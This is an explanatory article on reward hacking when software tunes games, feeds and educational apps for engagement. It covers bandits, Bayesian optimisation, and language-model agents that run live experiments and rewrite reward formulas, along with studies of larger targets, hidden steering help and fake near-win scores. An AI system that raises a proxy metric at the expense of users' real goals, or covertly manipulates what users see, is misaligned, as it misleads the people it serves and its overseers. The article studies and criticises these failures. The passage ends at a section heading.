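# Reward hacking by automated tuning of products for engagement

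## How does software tune a product, and when does that become reward hacking?

Companies that run games, apps and websites often let software tune part of the design. A program changes a setting, measures how people respond, keeps the change if a chosen number goes up, and tries again. The number often measures engagement, meaning how much people use the product, through time spent, rounds played, clicks, replies or return visits. Engineers use this method to set the difficulty of game levels, the timing of notifications and the order of posts in a social feed. Reward hacking happens when the number rises but the change does nothing for the purpose behind it, or works against that purpose. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect a numerical reward, but much simpler software can fail in the same way.

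### A game with one dial

Battleship Numberline is an online game that gives children practice in estimating numbers. In one mode, players see a line from 0 to 100 and a number, such as 20, that marks the position of a hidden submarine. They click where they think 20 belongs on the line to drop a bomb there. They see an explosion and get a gold star if they hit the submarine, or see a splash and a correction if they miss. Nobody wins or loses, and players can continue for as long as they like.

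The relevant setting is target size, which Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013) express as an error tolerance in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*. A player who clicks at 29 when the submarine is at 20 is off by 9% of the line. That click is a hit if the target extends 10% of the line to either side of the true position, but a miss if it extends only 5%.

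Now suppose that software chooses the target size and is instructed only to maximise play time. The algorithm and the decision rule that change the size are the *tuner*. Target size is a *parameter*, a setting that someone can change without rebuilding the product. All the combinations of parameters that the tuner may choose from make up the *design space*, which grows quickly as parameters are added. One experiment by Lomas and colleagues varied two kinds of target, nine sizes, eight time limits, four rules for ordering the questions and 25 sets of questions, for a total of 14,400 designs. The main reason to use a tuner is that no designer will playtest that many versions of a game.

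The tuner maximises play time, a measured *proxy* for the *true objective*, which for a pupil is presumably to get better at placing numbers on a line. Any difference between the two that can change which design wins is a *misspecification*.

If the target is widened until it extends 20% of the line to either side, a player who ignores the number and always clicks the middle will hit every target between 30 and 70. At 50%, that player never misses. The game still has the stars and the explosions, but it no longer requires any estimating. If children play this version for longer than the others, the tuner keeps it. A *degenerate design* is one like this, which scores at or near the top on the proxy but is useless for the product's purpose. There is some evidence for this worry from real play. In the experiments of Lomas and colleagues, the versions that held players longest also produced the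 slowest learning.

### The A/B test

Most tuners rely on A/B tests, which assign users at random to versions of a product and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the design. If children picked their own target size, the ones who picked large targets might differ from the rest in skill or patience, and that could explain a difference in play time.

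*Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025) describes how game companies run such tests on level difficulty, reward systems, in-game economies and prices, with outcomes that include engagement, retention and revenue. Some companies also test systems that adjust the difficulty for each player during play. Runge notes that teams releasing new content every week have at most a week to measure each event, whereas the effect of a change to how players progress may show up only in long-term retention.

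An A/B test only compares versions of a product. A person then decides what to do, and can notice that the winning version looks silly. An automated tuner replaces that decision with a rule that uses only the numbers someone has connected to it.

The other drawback of a plain A/B test is that it can take a long time and send many visitors to the worse version. *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy* (Scott, 2014) gives the example of a website where version A leads to a purchase or sign-up on 0.1% of visits and version B on 0.11%. A traditional experiment needs about 4.5 million visits to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference, and half of those visits go to the worse version. At 100 visits a day, the experiment would last about 125 years.

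### Thompson sampling

A bandit algorithm shifts users towards the better-scoring version while the experiment is still running, so fewer of them see the lower-scoring one. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds wants to find the best one without wasting many coins on the others. Each version of the product is an "arm". The arm with the best record so far may just have been lucky, so the algorithm has to keep trying the others occasionally.

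Thompson sampling, a rule from 1933, handles this in a loop:

1. For each arm, work out a probability distribution over its true success rate, given the results so far.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Give the next user the arm with the highest draw.
4. Record what the user does, update that arm's distribution, and go back to step 2.

For example, a tuner might compare two arms in the number-line game, small targets and large ones, and count a success when a player continues to another round. So far 60 of 100 players have continued with small targets and 75 of 100 with large ones. If the tuner starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution for each arm's success rate is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters are the successes plus one and the failures plus one. Small targets get Beta(61, 41) and large targets get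 Beta(76, 26).

The first has a mean of 61/102, or 59.8%, and a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points. The second has a mean of 74.5% and a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. The means differ by 14.7 points, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 6.5 points, so the difference is about 2.3 standard deviations above zero. The probability that large targets have the higher continuation rate is therefore about 99%.

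Thompson sampling uses this chance as the probability of showing a version to the next user. In Scott's illustration, a version with a 23% chance of being the best is shown to the next user with 23% probability. In the game, about 99 of the next 100 players get large targets. With less data, the split would be more even. If only ten players had tried each version, and six had continued with small targets and eight with large ones, the chance that large targets are better would be about 82%, and roughly one in five of the next players would still get small targets.

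The method works very well for its intended job. Scott simulated the 0.1% against 0.11% problem 100 times and ended each run once the value that might still be lost by stopping fell below 1%. The bandit picked the right version in 84 runs. It lost fewer than ten conversions (purchases or sign-ups) in about two thirds of the runs, whereas a traditional experiment of comparable power would lose hundreds.

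The same efficiency becomes a problem when the proxy is wrong. Once 99% of players have large targets, a teacher who asks a month later whether children learned more with small targets will find very few who had small ones. To answer that question well, someone would have had to measure learning from the start or deliberately keep some players on small targets.

### Bayesian optimisation

In the form just described, Thompson sampling estimates each arm separately. Results for a 10% target don't change the estimate for a 12% target, although the two versions would feel almost the same to a player. This hardly matters with two arms, but five parameters with ten values each make 100,000 arms, and very few products have enough users to test them all.

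Bayesian optimisation replaces the separate tallies with one model of how the score depends on the parameters, and uses it to pick the next design to try. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a bell curve for the score of every possible design, tested or not. The curve has a best estimate (μ) and a standard deviation (σ) that measures the uncertainty. The model assumes that similar designs have similar scores, and that the similarity fades as designs get further apart. A test of the 10% target therefore sharpens the estimate a great deal at 10%, nearly as much at 12%, and hardly at all at 40%. On a plot, the model appears as a band that is narrow at each tested design and wider between them.

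The tuner then needs a rule for choosing where to test next. Always picking the highest estimate would leave it stuck near the first decent design, and always picking the greatest uncertainty would waste users on hopeless ones. A popular compromise is *expected improvement*, which Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient tuning of online systems using Bayesian optimization*, explain with Facebook's systems as the example. Let b be the best score so far. The improvement from testing a design is its score minus b if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The tuner averages this over the design's bell curve. For a normal distribution the average has an exact formula:

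EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The first term is large when the estimate is high, and the second is large when the estimate is uncertain.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the best target size so far keeps 75% of players for another round. A slightly larger target has an estimate of 76% with a standard deviation of 1 point, because the tuner has already tested similar sizes. A much larger target has an estimate of only 74%, but with a standard deviation of 5 points. The formula gives an expected improvement of about 1.1 points for the slightly larger target and about 1.5 for the much larger one. The tuner therefore tests the much larger target, although it is expected to keep fewer players, because it might turn out to keep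 many more. This is a sensible way to search, but it also leads the tuner to test designs that nobody has any experience with.

After each test, the model updates and the rule picks the next settings to try. This approach needs fewer users because each result also helps the model predict how similar settings will perform. If performance changes smoothly between settings, a few dozen well-chosen tests can replace thousands of separate ones, and the tuner can skip settings that the model predicts will do poorly. Letham and colleagues report that Facebook routinely tuned up to 20 parameters together, where grid search or manual tuning could manage only a couple. If the smoothness assumption is false, for example because players react badly to one particular threshold, the model's predictions will be wrong there.

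Live experiments are slow and noisy, which the textbook version does not account for. A single A/B test can take a week or longer, so Facebook often ran up to 50 configurations in parallel. Noise also makes the best score so far uncertain, because a mediocre design may have scored well by chance. Letham and colleagues handle this by simulating many plausible sets of true scores for the designs already tested, calculating the expected improvement under each set, and averaging the results.

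In one of their examples, Facebook tuned seven settings of the software that runs its web servers, aiming to cut processor use without raising peak memory. It tried 100 configurations, the first 30 of them random, and made the best settings the defaults. Unlike in the submarine game, the proxy and the true objective were almost the same, because the engineers wanted lower processor use and measured processor use. When the same mathematics is used to maximize minutes of play, any flaw in that proxy affects the result.

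### Tuners in live products

LinkedIn published one of the clearer accounts of a tuner working on an everyday product, its feed. The feed mixes updates from contacts, news, advertisements and job recommendations. For each item, separate models predict how likely the member is to take various actions, and the feed sorts items by a weighted sum of these predictions. Engineers used to find the weights by hand, through repeated A/B tests, and had to start again whenever the system changed.

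The replacement, which Agarwal and colleagues (2018) describe in *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems*, combines the two methods above. A Gaussian process models how the metrics depend on the weights, and a version of Thompson sampling gives each setting a share of members in line with its chance of being the best. The system recalculates once an hour. It derives each member's setting from the member's ID, so that the feed stays stable when the page reloads. A small share of the trials uses weights drawn at random from the whole space. In one example, the search had begun to settle after about 15 rounds, but a further random trial shifted it, and by round 30 it had settled somewhere else.

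LinkedIn wanted to increase "viral actions", the fraction of feed sessions in which the member likes, comments on or shares something. The other two metrics, sessions with activity on the feed and sessions with a job application, could fall by at most 1%. Metrics with this kind of limit are called *guardrail metrics*. Agarwal and colleagues reported that the setting the tuner found in 36 hours gave substantial gains in the metrics over the best setting from seven days of manual work. All three metrics count things that members do. A job application is probably close to something a member wants from LinkedIn, but a like is further away, and a comment can just as easily come from annoyance.

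Simpler bandits are common. Yelp's *Lessons from A/B Testing on Bandit Subjects* (2022) mentions many running at the company, on page content, ad formats, and the channel and timing of messages to users. Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?*, part of the documentation for a commercial testing product, recommends bandits when the decision is purely about which version does best on a single metric. That advice is sound, but the condition is fairly demanding. Headline tests may meet it if clicks are all the publisher wants, while the design of an educational game does not.

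### Agents that propose and run the experiments

The tuners described so far choose values for parameters that an engineer has listed in advance. Since about 2025, companies have begun to hand more of the job to agents, which are language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) that software runs in a loop with access to tools. An agent can read the records of past experiments, write new code, start a test and use the results in its next proposal.

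*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on Google's Gemini models, that tunes YouTube's recommendation model. An offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the model and score them on logged data. An online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, assigns live traffic to the best, collects the results and shuts down tests that have dropped out of the top group. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. The team roughly estimates that people working by hand run about one to ten experiments a week, while the agents run on the order of a hundred.

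The agents may also rewrite the reward. YouTube's ranking model trains on a score that a formula computes from user behaviour, and one agent persona is assigned to improve the formula. It queries the logs for patterns, such as shared videos also getting more watch time, and edits the code accordingly. It compares formulas using a separate check, for instance how closely the model's predictions match which videos people watched for a long time. It cannot compare them by how well the model learns them, because an easy target such as clicks alone will always look better than a harder one that includes satisfaction. One rewritten formula added a signal for whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. It raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17% and the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. These gains are small, but on average the agents' changes beat 64% of the manual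 launches there over six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the local one.

Wang and colleagues warn that a model might do better on a poorly defined reward "to the detriment of user satisfaction". Their safeguard is a live test against what they call north star metrics, the delayed business measures that the company ultimately goes by. But they also describe satisfaction as something that nobody can observe directly, so these metrics are proxies too, though better ones than the training reward. A live test can therefore reveal a gap between the training reward and the business metrics, but not one between those metrics and satisfaction.

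At Google Discover, a content feed, the agents tune ranking weights and thresholds. In *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposes configurations with a written reason for each, a second discards the weak ones, and a third prepares the A/B test, including the traffic split and duration. A person must review the test before it starts. In the final ranking stage, a diversity metric rose by 3.43% and two engagement metrics rose by 0.21% and 0.29%. The rise in diversity is the opposite of the best-known worry about tuning for engagement, that it narrows what people see. Diversity was among the agents' targets, which surely explains the rise. Wu and colleagues identify the two engagement metrics only as "engagement metric 1" and "2", so outsiders cannot tell what users did more of.

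Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gave its agent more freedom. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on the shopping side of the app, where the target was the value of sales, not engagement. The agent tried five strategies in eight days, each on 10% of live traffic. Human experts could stop a strategy that put the whole system at risk, but they did not modify strategies or question the agent's judgement of benefits. The second strategy raised sales while all four guardrail metrics fell slightly. The agent then changed its approach, and the fifth strategy raised sales by 4.8% with all four guardrails slightly up. Human experts had needed 14 days and ten rounds to raise sales by 2.7%.

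That result is impressive, but the confidence intervals for the four guardrail gains all include zero, so "no clear harm" is a fairer reading than "improvement". The guardrails were also all measures of how the company is doing: watch time, live-stream sales, total platform sales and total orders. Returned goods and regretted purchases could have increased without changing any of them.

Other teams keep the agent further from the public. The system in *AutoLR* (2026) works alone up to packaging a candidate that has passed offline evaluation, and automated live experiments are a long-term goal. In *MLE Agents* (2026), people control the objective, the final review of the model and the online experiment. That project raised search volume by 0.23%, an ambiguous result because people search more when search is useful but also when their first attempt fails. The approach is also spreading beyond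 recommendation. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published instructions for a general loop in which a team states an improvement goal and the system decides what to try. The system implements each change behind a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on or off without a new release.

### When tuning becomes reward hacking

In product tuning, reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that lowers the true objective or fails to raise it. Identifying it always requires a comparison with another design, usually the one the tuner replaced. For example, a submarine game with large targets may still teach children something. It is a case of reward hacking if the tuner switched to large targets because they increased play time, and children learn no more than they did with the previous design.

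Reward hacking can happen without a culprit, despite its name. The calculation behind the two Beta distributions used only the counts of children who continued, which were 75 of 100 in one group and 60 of 100 in the other. The 75 may have been absorbed in estimating numbers, or they may have found out that they could not miss. Either way, the counts produce the same distributions and the same 99% share of traffic. The search selects whatever scores well, and it can do so without representing the loophole or intending to exploit it.

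The people involved can be blameless in the same way. Whoever chose play time as the target may care a lot about learning, and may have reasoned, plausibly, that children who play longer practise more. That could even be true of the handful of versions a designer would draw up by hand. The problem arises when a tuner can reach designs that make children play longer without practising more.

A language-model agent works from a goal stated in plain words and writes out reasons for its proposals, so it could in principle point out that a win looks suspicious. Software that only updates a Beta distribution cannot do this. But the agent could also find loopholes that no list of parameters contained. In the systems at YouTube, Discover and Kuaishou, measured results still largely determine which designs go forward, so reward hacking can occur without any scheming by the agent.

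Some bad outcomes of automated tuning are measurement errors rather than reward hacking. Scott describes a shop where version A does slightly better on weekdays, when people browse, and version B does much better at weekends, when they buy. A fast bandit can settle on A before it has any weekend data. A doesn't really have higher sales, and a longer test would correct the mistake. In reward hacking, the measurement is correct. Play time really is higher with large targets, and data from another million players would only strengthen the evidence for that.

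The definition also depends on whose objective is meant. Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016), in *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*, concluded from experiments with bandits on a game that human participation is "essential" if such systems are to optimise for the right metric. The user, the designer and the company can each have a different view of which metric is right. LinkedIn valued viral actions partly because they lead to more sessions and more revenue. If a feed setting produces more likes and more revenue but a less useful hour for the member, the tuner has served the company's objective and failed the member's. People who disagree about whether this is reward hacking can both be correct if they have different parties in mind. Designers also have their own objectives. Runge reports a concern among game designers that optimisation by experiment may compromise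 the art of the game, a loss that might not matter to the players or the company.

Reward hacking can also hurt the company. Battleship Numberline ran on BrainPOP, a site popular with classroom teachers, and children played it mostly during school hours. The teacher decides whether the class plays it again. A version with enormous targets could beat every other version on play time this month, but schools could drop the game next year when teachers notice that their pupils still cannot place 20 on a number line.

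## What happened when games were tuned for play time?

In the spring of 2012, Lomas and colleagues gave some of BrainPOP's players a target covering 40% of the number line. They thought this version looked too easy and included it to find the point at which children get bored and leave, but they never found that point.

The software in that experiment assigned designs at random, without a tuner, and the researchers compared them afterwards. The results show which designs a tuner for play time would have favoured, but not how a real tuner behaves. Most of the evidence from games is of this kind. The exceptions below are a pair of bandit experiments and a study that used Bayesian optimisation on Flappy Bird.

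### Larger targets and longer play

Lomas and colleagues wanted to test the inverted-U hypothesis, a popular idea in psychology and game design that people like a moderate challenge best. If they do, play time should rise as a game gets easier, peak, and then fall. Researchers disagree about where the peak is. One put it at a 50% chance of success and another at 25–40%, while a study of online chess players found that they most enjoyed games they had about a 20% chance of winning.

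The first experiment ran from December 2011 to March 2012 and covered 10,478 game sessions. It compared three target sizes and two modes of play: the submarine game, and a version in which children could see a ship on the line and had to type the number that marked its position. Every child got the same 20 whole numbers in random order, and could make at most 80 estimates. These are the averages for each target size:

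| Target extends to either side by | Hits | Estimates made | Answering time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the line | 29.2% | 12.6 | 60.9 seconds | 78.8% |
| 5% of the line | 43.3% | 14.6 | 66.5 seconds | 79.5% |
| 10% of the line | 62.8% | 17.0 | 71.6 seconds | 79.6% |

Children with the largest targets made 34% more estimates than those with the smallest, and spent 18% longer on them. Accuracy was almost the same in all three groups, so they weren't more careless. Sessions were short at every target size. The average child spent about a minute answering, compared with about 20 minutes of play in the classroom experiments that had shown the game to improve estimation.

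Children made 17.0 estimates in 60.3 seconds in submarine mode, where they clicked, and 12.2 estimates in 73.3 seconds in ship mode, where they typed, which takes longer. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance. An automated tuner would therefore have chosen submarines if told to maximise estimates, but ships if told to maximise time. To get round this conflict, Lomas and colleagues multiplied the two numbers and took the logarithm, and on that scale the modes did not differ significantly.

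Counting estimates and seconds equally is a reasonable way to put everything on one graph. It would be harder to defend as a target for a tuner, because nothing about the game's purpose implies that the two should have equal weight. If the purpose is practice, the number of estimates is surely the better proxy, since a child who takes nine seconds to type an answer gets no more practice from it than a child who clicks in four.

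The second experiment was much larger, with 14,400 designs and 69,642 sessions between March and May 2012. Target sizes ran from 4% to 40% of the line and time limits from 2 to 30 seconds, and a four-question pretest sorted players into stronger and weaker halves. Play increased with target size up to the 40% maximum. It also increased with the time limit, and the shortest limits discouraged players more than any other setting did. When Lomas and colleagues combined all the settings into a predicted success rate for each design, play rose with the success rate across the whole range, along a slightly curved line.

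The study had little data on success rates above 90%, so players may get bored somewhere above that level. Within the range tested, though, a tuner for play time would have increased target size to the upper limit.

Both ease and variety kept children playing. In one condition, the game repeated a question immediately after a miss. This raised the success rate a good deal but had almost no effect on how much children played, and only weaker players showed any increase. Variety mattered more. Among stronger players, a harder set of 45 fractions held attention longer than an easy set of 15. Lomas suggests the maxim "Not too hard, not too boring" in *Design Fellow at UC San Diego*, a personal web page that looks back on experiments with more than 100,000 subjects.

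A tuner that controlled the number of fractions would have found the improvement from added variety, and children would have practised 45 fractions when they might have had 15. Tuning for play time can favour a change that helps learning and a change that hurts it in the same experiment. It would have had a less welcome effect in an earlier set of A/B tests that Lomas and colleagues describe. Players left sooner when a game offered bonus coins, an optional extra challenge, so a tuner would have removed the coins.

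### Did the children learn less?

Lomas and colleagues tested how large targets affected learning by measuring how fast players' errors shrank with practice. They analysed the first 30 estimates from each of 1,392 players who were working on decimals, got their questions in random order and made more than 30 estimates. Errors shrank more slowly for players with large targets than for players with small ones (p = 0.02).

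One likely reason is that the game shows a correction only after a miss. A child whose estimate is off by 15% of the line gets a correction if the target is small, but a gold star if the target is very large.

Lomas and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in this finding. Estimating for a large target might involve a different kind of learning from estimating for a small one, which would make the comparison unfair. The 1,392 players are about 2% of the sessions, and they may not be typical, since they made more than 30 estimates in a game that most children leave after about 15. The most serious worry is attrition, because if different kinds of children quit the hard and easy versions, the ones who remain are no longer comparable, even though the software assigned them at random.

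That could have produced the result here, because weaker players improved faster than stronger ones. A higher proportion of weaker players among those with small and medium targets would have made small targets seem more effective for learning. Lomas and colleagues found that the proportion of weaker players differed by only two percentage points between conditions, too little to explain the effect. They still call their evidence preliminary, which seems right for a single test with p = 0.02 on a selected group.

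There is a further gap between learning more slowly and learning less. Children with large targets also make more estimates, and the extra practice might make up for the slower rate. A rough calculation suggests how much it could make up. Lomas and colleagues measured improvement against the logarithm of the number of estimates, because early practice helps more than late practice:

improvement = rate × ln(number of estimates)

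In the first experiment, children made 12.6 estimates with the smallest targets and 17.0 with the largest, about a third more. If improvement grows with the logarithm of the number of estimates, which rises from 2.53 to 2.83, the extra practice would produce only about 12% more improvement at the same rate of learning. Large targets would therefore produce less improvement overall if they slowed learning by more than about 11%. This is only a guide, because it combines averages from one experiment with a learning model from the other.

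Lomas and colleagues compared rates rather than totals, so we can't tell from their data whether a switch to large targets would count as reward hacking. Children still improved with large targets, so even the 40% version was not a fully degenerate design. A short test at the end of each session, taken by everyone who started, would have come closer to an answer, although children who had already left would have been hard to test.

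### A bandit takes over the choice

Two 2016 experiments compared bandit algorithms with random assignment on a game. The bandits explored the design space quickly and automatically picked the configuration that scored best. The experiments led Lomas and colleagues to insist that a person check the metric.

The same experiments prompted a discussion of ethics in education. A bandit can seem like the kinder method because fewer pupils get a poor version while researchers collect data, but the strength of that argument depends on what "poor" means. If a poor version is one that children leave early, and the result on learning rates holds, a bandit would give fewer children the small targets, even though children learned fastest with them.

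### Flappy Bird and the hidden helper

Lomas and colleagues thought that children kept playing the number-line game because they were succeeding, but that success should motivate players more when they can credit it to their own ability. A player who notices a gigantic target may credit the game instead. If they are right, the most engaging design would help players a lot without their noticing.

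Khajah, Roads and colleagues tested something very close to this in *Designing Engaging Games Using Bayesian Optimization*. In Flappy Bird, the player flaps a bird's wings to keep it in the air and steer it through gaps between vertical pipes. Players could see two of the three parameters, the horizontal distance between pipes and the height of the gap. The third was a hidden force that nudged the bird towards the next gap whenever the player flapped. At its maximum, almost any action would succeed. At moderate levels, people who tried the game informally did not notice it.

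The players were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each had to play for 60 seconds to earn the payment. Then a button appeared that let them stop and collect it, and they knew they would earn nothing more by continuing. Voluntary play time was the time from when the button appeared until they clicked it. This is a fairly demanding measure of engagement, since the workers could have moved on to another paid job.

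Khajah and colleagues ran the study twice. The first time, they gave each of 958 people a random design from the design space. The second time, they started from scratch with 201 people. The first 55 got designs spread across the space, and an automated tuner chose designs for the rest, using Thompson sampling with a Gaussian process. The best design was almost exactly the same in both studies, and the tuner found it with about a fifth as many players.

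The tuner also needed a model of how a design affects play time, since most people quit at once and a few play for minutes. Khajah and colleagues used

V = C × T

where V is voluntary play time, C is 1 if the person continues and 0 if not, and T is how long they play if they do continue. The appeal of a design could affect both the chance of continuing and the time. Before testing anyone, they ran simulations with four possible distributions for T, and then checked each one against synthetic players who followed each of the four. A log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, found good designs most reliably even when the synthetic players behaved differently. The simulations guard against a wrong assumption about the spread of play times. Whether play time is worth maximising is a separate question that they could not address.

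The tuner maximised players' guesses about how long other people would play, rather than actual play time. After clicking the button, players saw how long they had continued and then made their guess. The tuner used these guesses because earlier trials had shown that they varied more smoothly than actual play. In the second study, the average guess was 23 seconds and the average actual time was 10 seconds. Only 20% of players continued, although 84% predicted that others would.

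So the proxy here was a forecast of a proxy, and an optimistic one. That needn't have spoiled the search, because a tuner only has to rank designs correctly, and guesses that are too high everywhere can still put them in the right order. It does affect how to read the headline result. The best design had a predicted play time of 30 seconds beyond the required minute, which Khajah and colleagues describe as a 50% increase in time on task. If actual play fell short of the guesses there by the same ratio as on average, the real figure would be nearer 13 seconds. (They also say that the extra time cuts a worker's rate of pay by two thirds, but 90 seconds of play for 60 seconds' money is a cut of one third.)

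Engagement was highest with a moderate amount of the hidden force. Without the force, changing the pipes made little or no difference to engagement. At the maximum, engagement was poor again because the bird visibly flew itself into the gap. The tuner could have selected this degenerate design, a game that nearly plays itself, but it selected a moderate force because people didn't like the game at the maximum.

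The Flappy Bird result is a counterexample to the idea that tuning for engagement always ends in absurdity, but it contradicts the number-line result less directly than it might seem to. The Flappy Bird tuner could remove all the difficulty from the game, while even the largest number-line target left plenty of ways to miss. The Flappy Bird players were also paid workers who could take another job, while the number-line players were schoolchildren who mostly played during school hours. A child may put up with a much duller game if the alternative is a worksheet.

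### Is hidden help a fault if players enjoy it?

Khajah and colleagues had a second source of evidence that their tuner had found a good game. In the second study, players answered six true-or-false questions, worded so that "true" meant an engaging experience. According to a model of those answers, the best design was close to the one with the highest guesses. Agreement between two such different measures makes it unlikely that the tuner had merely found a quirk in one, such as a design that made people bad at guessing.

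Players said they enjoyed the game more, which is most of what anyone could ask of a game that exists only to entertain, and it is hard to name a purpose the design failed to serve. There is also no more honest version of Flappy Bird to compare it with, since someone made up the gravity and the strength of each flap, and a force that steers the bird is one more made-up rule. On this view, the hidden helper is ordinary good design and the tuner worked as it should.

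The case against the help depends on why players enjoyed it. Khajah and colleagues think it worked because players credited their success to their own competence. If so, some of their enjoyment came from a mistaken belief about their skill. People who play to pass the time may not care, but those who want to get good at a difficult game have felt more improvement than they made. A questionnaire about engagement won't reveal this because it measures how players feel, not how much they have improved.

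Players may have stopped at maximum assistance, where results were poor, because the help became obvious and they felt tricked or patronised. They may also have just been bored, since the game left them almost nothing to do. The study's design can't separate these explanations. A fair test of whether players mind the help would give everyone the same moderate amount and tell only half of them about it.

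The objection is much stronger for an educational game. If the number-line game secretly moved the submarine a little towards each click, children would hit it more often, feel more capable and perhaps play longer, but they would get false information about where 20 is. Khajah and colleagues mention educational games as one reason for their research, because more time on task should ultimately lead to better learning. That reasoning assumes that the task stays the same as the time increases, but hidden help changes the task.

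### Faked near-wins in a maths program

In a later experiment, Khajah, Mozer and colleagues applied covert manipulation directly to education. *Boosting Engagement With Educational Software Using Near Wins* uses an idea from slot machines. Gamblers who get two cherries and a lemon have lost, but feeling that they nearly won can keep them playing. In one earlier study of a rigged slot machine, people played longest when about 30% of the results were near-wins.

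The new experiment used Woot Math, an online program that teaches fractions. After each lesson, a bar fills up to show the pupil's score, from zero to three stars, and the pupil needs at least one star to move on. The software sometimes exaggerated the score so that the bar stopped just short of the next star. For example, a pupil with a true score of 0.4 would see a score between 0.9 and 1.0. The exaggeration never changed the number of stars, so it didn't make anyone pass or fail. For each session, the software randomly set the probability of showing these fake near-wins to between 10% and 90%, again without using a tuner.

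Khajah and colleagues say they use engagement as a proxy for learning because measuring learning would require tests before and after in a controlled setting. They measured engagement by whether the pupil repeated the lesson.

The fake near-wins, which the software assigned at random, had no reliable effect on whether pupils repeated a lesson. After exclusions, the analysis covered 29,470 lessons by 5,953 pupils, and statistical models that included the manipulation predicted repeats no better than models that left it out. The result was the same for the 503 pupils who had completed at least ten lessons without a perfect score. Among pupils who had not earned their first star, those who saw a score just below it were more likely to try again, but that group included pupils who really had come close and may have tried again because they could tell they were nearly there.

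This shows the risk of learning from past data without random assignment. A tuner that did so could easily have inferred that near-wins cause pupils to repeat lessons, and started producing near-wins.

The null result is less reassuring when an automated tuner chooses the settings. If fake scores make no difference to repeats, a tuner that maximises repeats could end up using them or not. Where it does use them, a pupil with a score of 0.4 believes that she is one or two answers away from passing, and the system doesn't record that she has been misled.

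Khajah and colleagues suspected that the manipulation was too weak, partly because the bar took at most 3.6 seconds to fill and suspense seemed to need seven or eight. They suggested adding sounds, such as the ticking of a roulette wheel, or showing pupils a fake ranking against other schools. They also proposed a controller that would predict each pupil's reaction and adjust the displayed score, even lowering it if that would make the pupil more likely to play again. It is hard to see how a teacher could accept tuning school marks this way, even if it doubled the number of repeated lessons, because the scorecard is supposed to tell pupils how they did.

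### A commercial puzzle game

The largest experiment on difficulty comes from a company with no educational purpose. In *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) analysed a trial in a free mobile puzzle game similar to Candy Crush, in which players clear levels by matching pieces of the same colour. The game earns money from advertisements and from selling coins, which players can spend on extras that make a level easier, on new lives when they run out, or on getting past a "gate". Gates appear every 20 levels from level 40 onwards, and players must either pay about a dollar or wait five days before trying higher levels.

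The company wanted to stop experienced players from leaving. Every midnight, its software counted how many rounds each player had played in the past week. Anyone who had played fewer than 20 got easier boards for the next day, and those who had played least got the easiest. The smallest adjustment raised the chance of matching colours next to each other by 20%, and the largest, for people who had played five rounds or fewer, raised it by 100%. The levels and their goals stayed the same, so the help was hidden, much like the nudge in Flappy Bird.

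A person wrote this rule in advance, and nothing searched for a better one, so this is automated adjustment but not automated tuning in the full sense. Ascarza and colleagues mention that computer scientists have built more advanced systems for adjusting difficulty, but they knew of no earlier research on how such systems affect players' behaviour and spending.

About 330,000 players qualified over roughly 50 days, and the company assigned 41.8% of them at random to the easier boards. On the first day, the easier boards raised the share of rounds won from 37% to 51%. Players in the easier group completed about 1.5 new levels, compared with 0.8 in the control group, and played 6.8 rounds, compared with 5.6. The share who came back the next day rose from 29.5% to 32.2%. After a month, players in the easier group had played about ten more rounds than the control group, which Ascarza and colleagues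 put at roughly a 20% increase in engagement.

As with the number-line game, people played more when the game was easier. This is probably the strongest evidence of the effect, because it came from a product that people choose to use in their own time, with a much larger sample and a month of follow-up. But it applies to people whose interest was already fading. The company didn't try easier boards on its keenest players, who might have found them dull.

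The effect on spending surprised the company, which had expected an easier game to sell fewer coins. Players of the easier game did use extras in a smaller share of rounds, 2.0% instead of 2.3%, because they needed them less. But they also played more rounds, so over the whole first day they used extras in about 8% more rounds than the control group. An automated tuner would therefore have made the game harder if it maximised extras per round, and easier if it maximised extras per day. This is the same kind of reversal as with submarines and ships, and here too both metrics are sensible ones for an analyst to track.

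Players with easier boards were also more willing to pay at the gates. The difference in real-money payments was small (about 1.24 versus 1.05 per 1,000 rounds played by people at a gate), and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the other effects (p = 0.025). Ascarza and colleagues' explanation is that people who have been moving quickly through the levels want to keep going, so a five-day wait bothers them more.

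None of this is reward hacking by the company's objective, because the company wanted people to play and spend more, and they did. The results for players were mixed. They won more often, which they presumably enjoyed, and hardly anyone spent money. But the easier boards also made them more eager to get past an obstacle that the company had put there to sell coins. The trial recorded rounds, returns and purchases, which can't be used to tell whether players were enjoying the game more or finding it harder to stop.

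The rule also gives the most help to people who have nearly stopped playing. Some of them were frustrated by a hard level and will be glad of an easier one. Others had decided to spend less time on their phones, but the software makes the game easier for them too. If a player gets back to 20 rounds a week, the boards return to their normal difficulty at midnight.

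## Why does maximising a proxy push designs to extremes?

In the number-line game, a tuner maximising play time would have chosen the largest target in the range, and would have gone higher if the range had allowed it. The same happens in a made-up game simple enough to work out by hand.

### Ten units of effort

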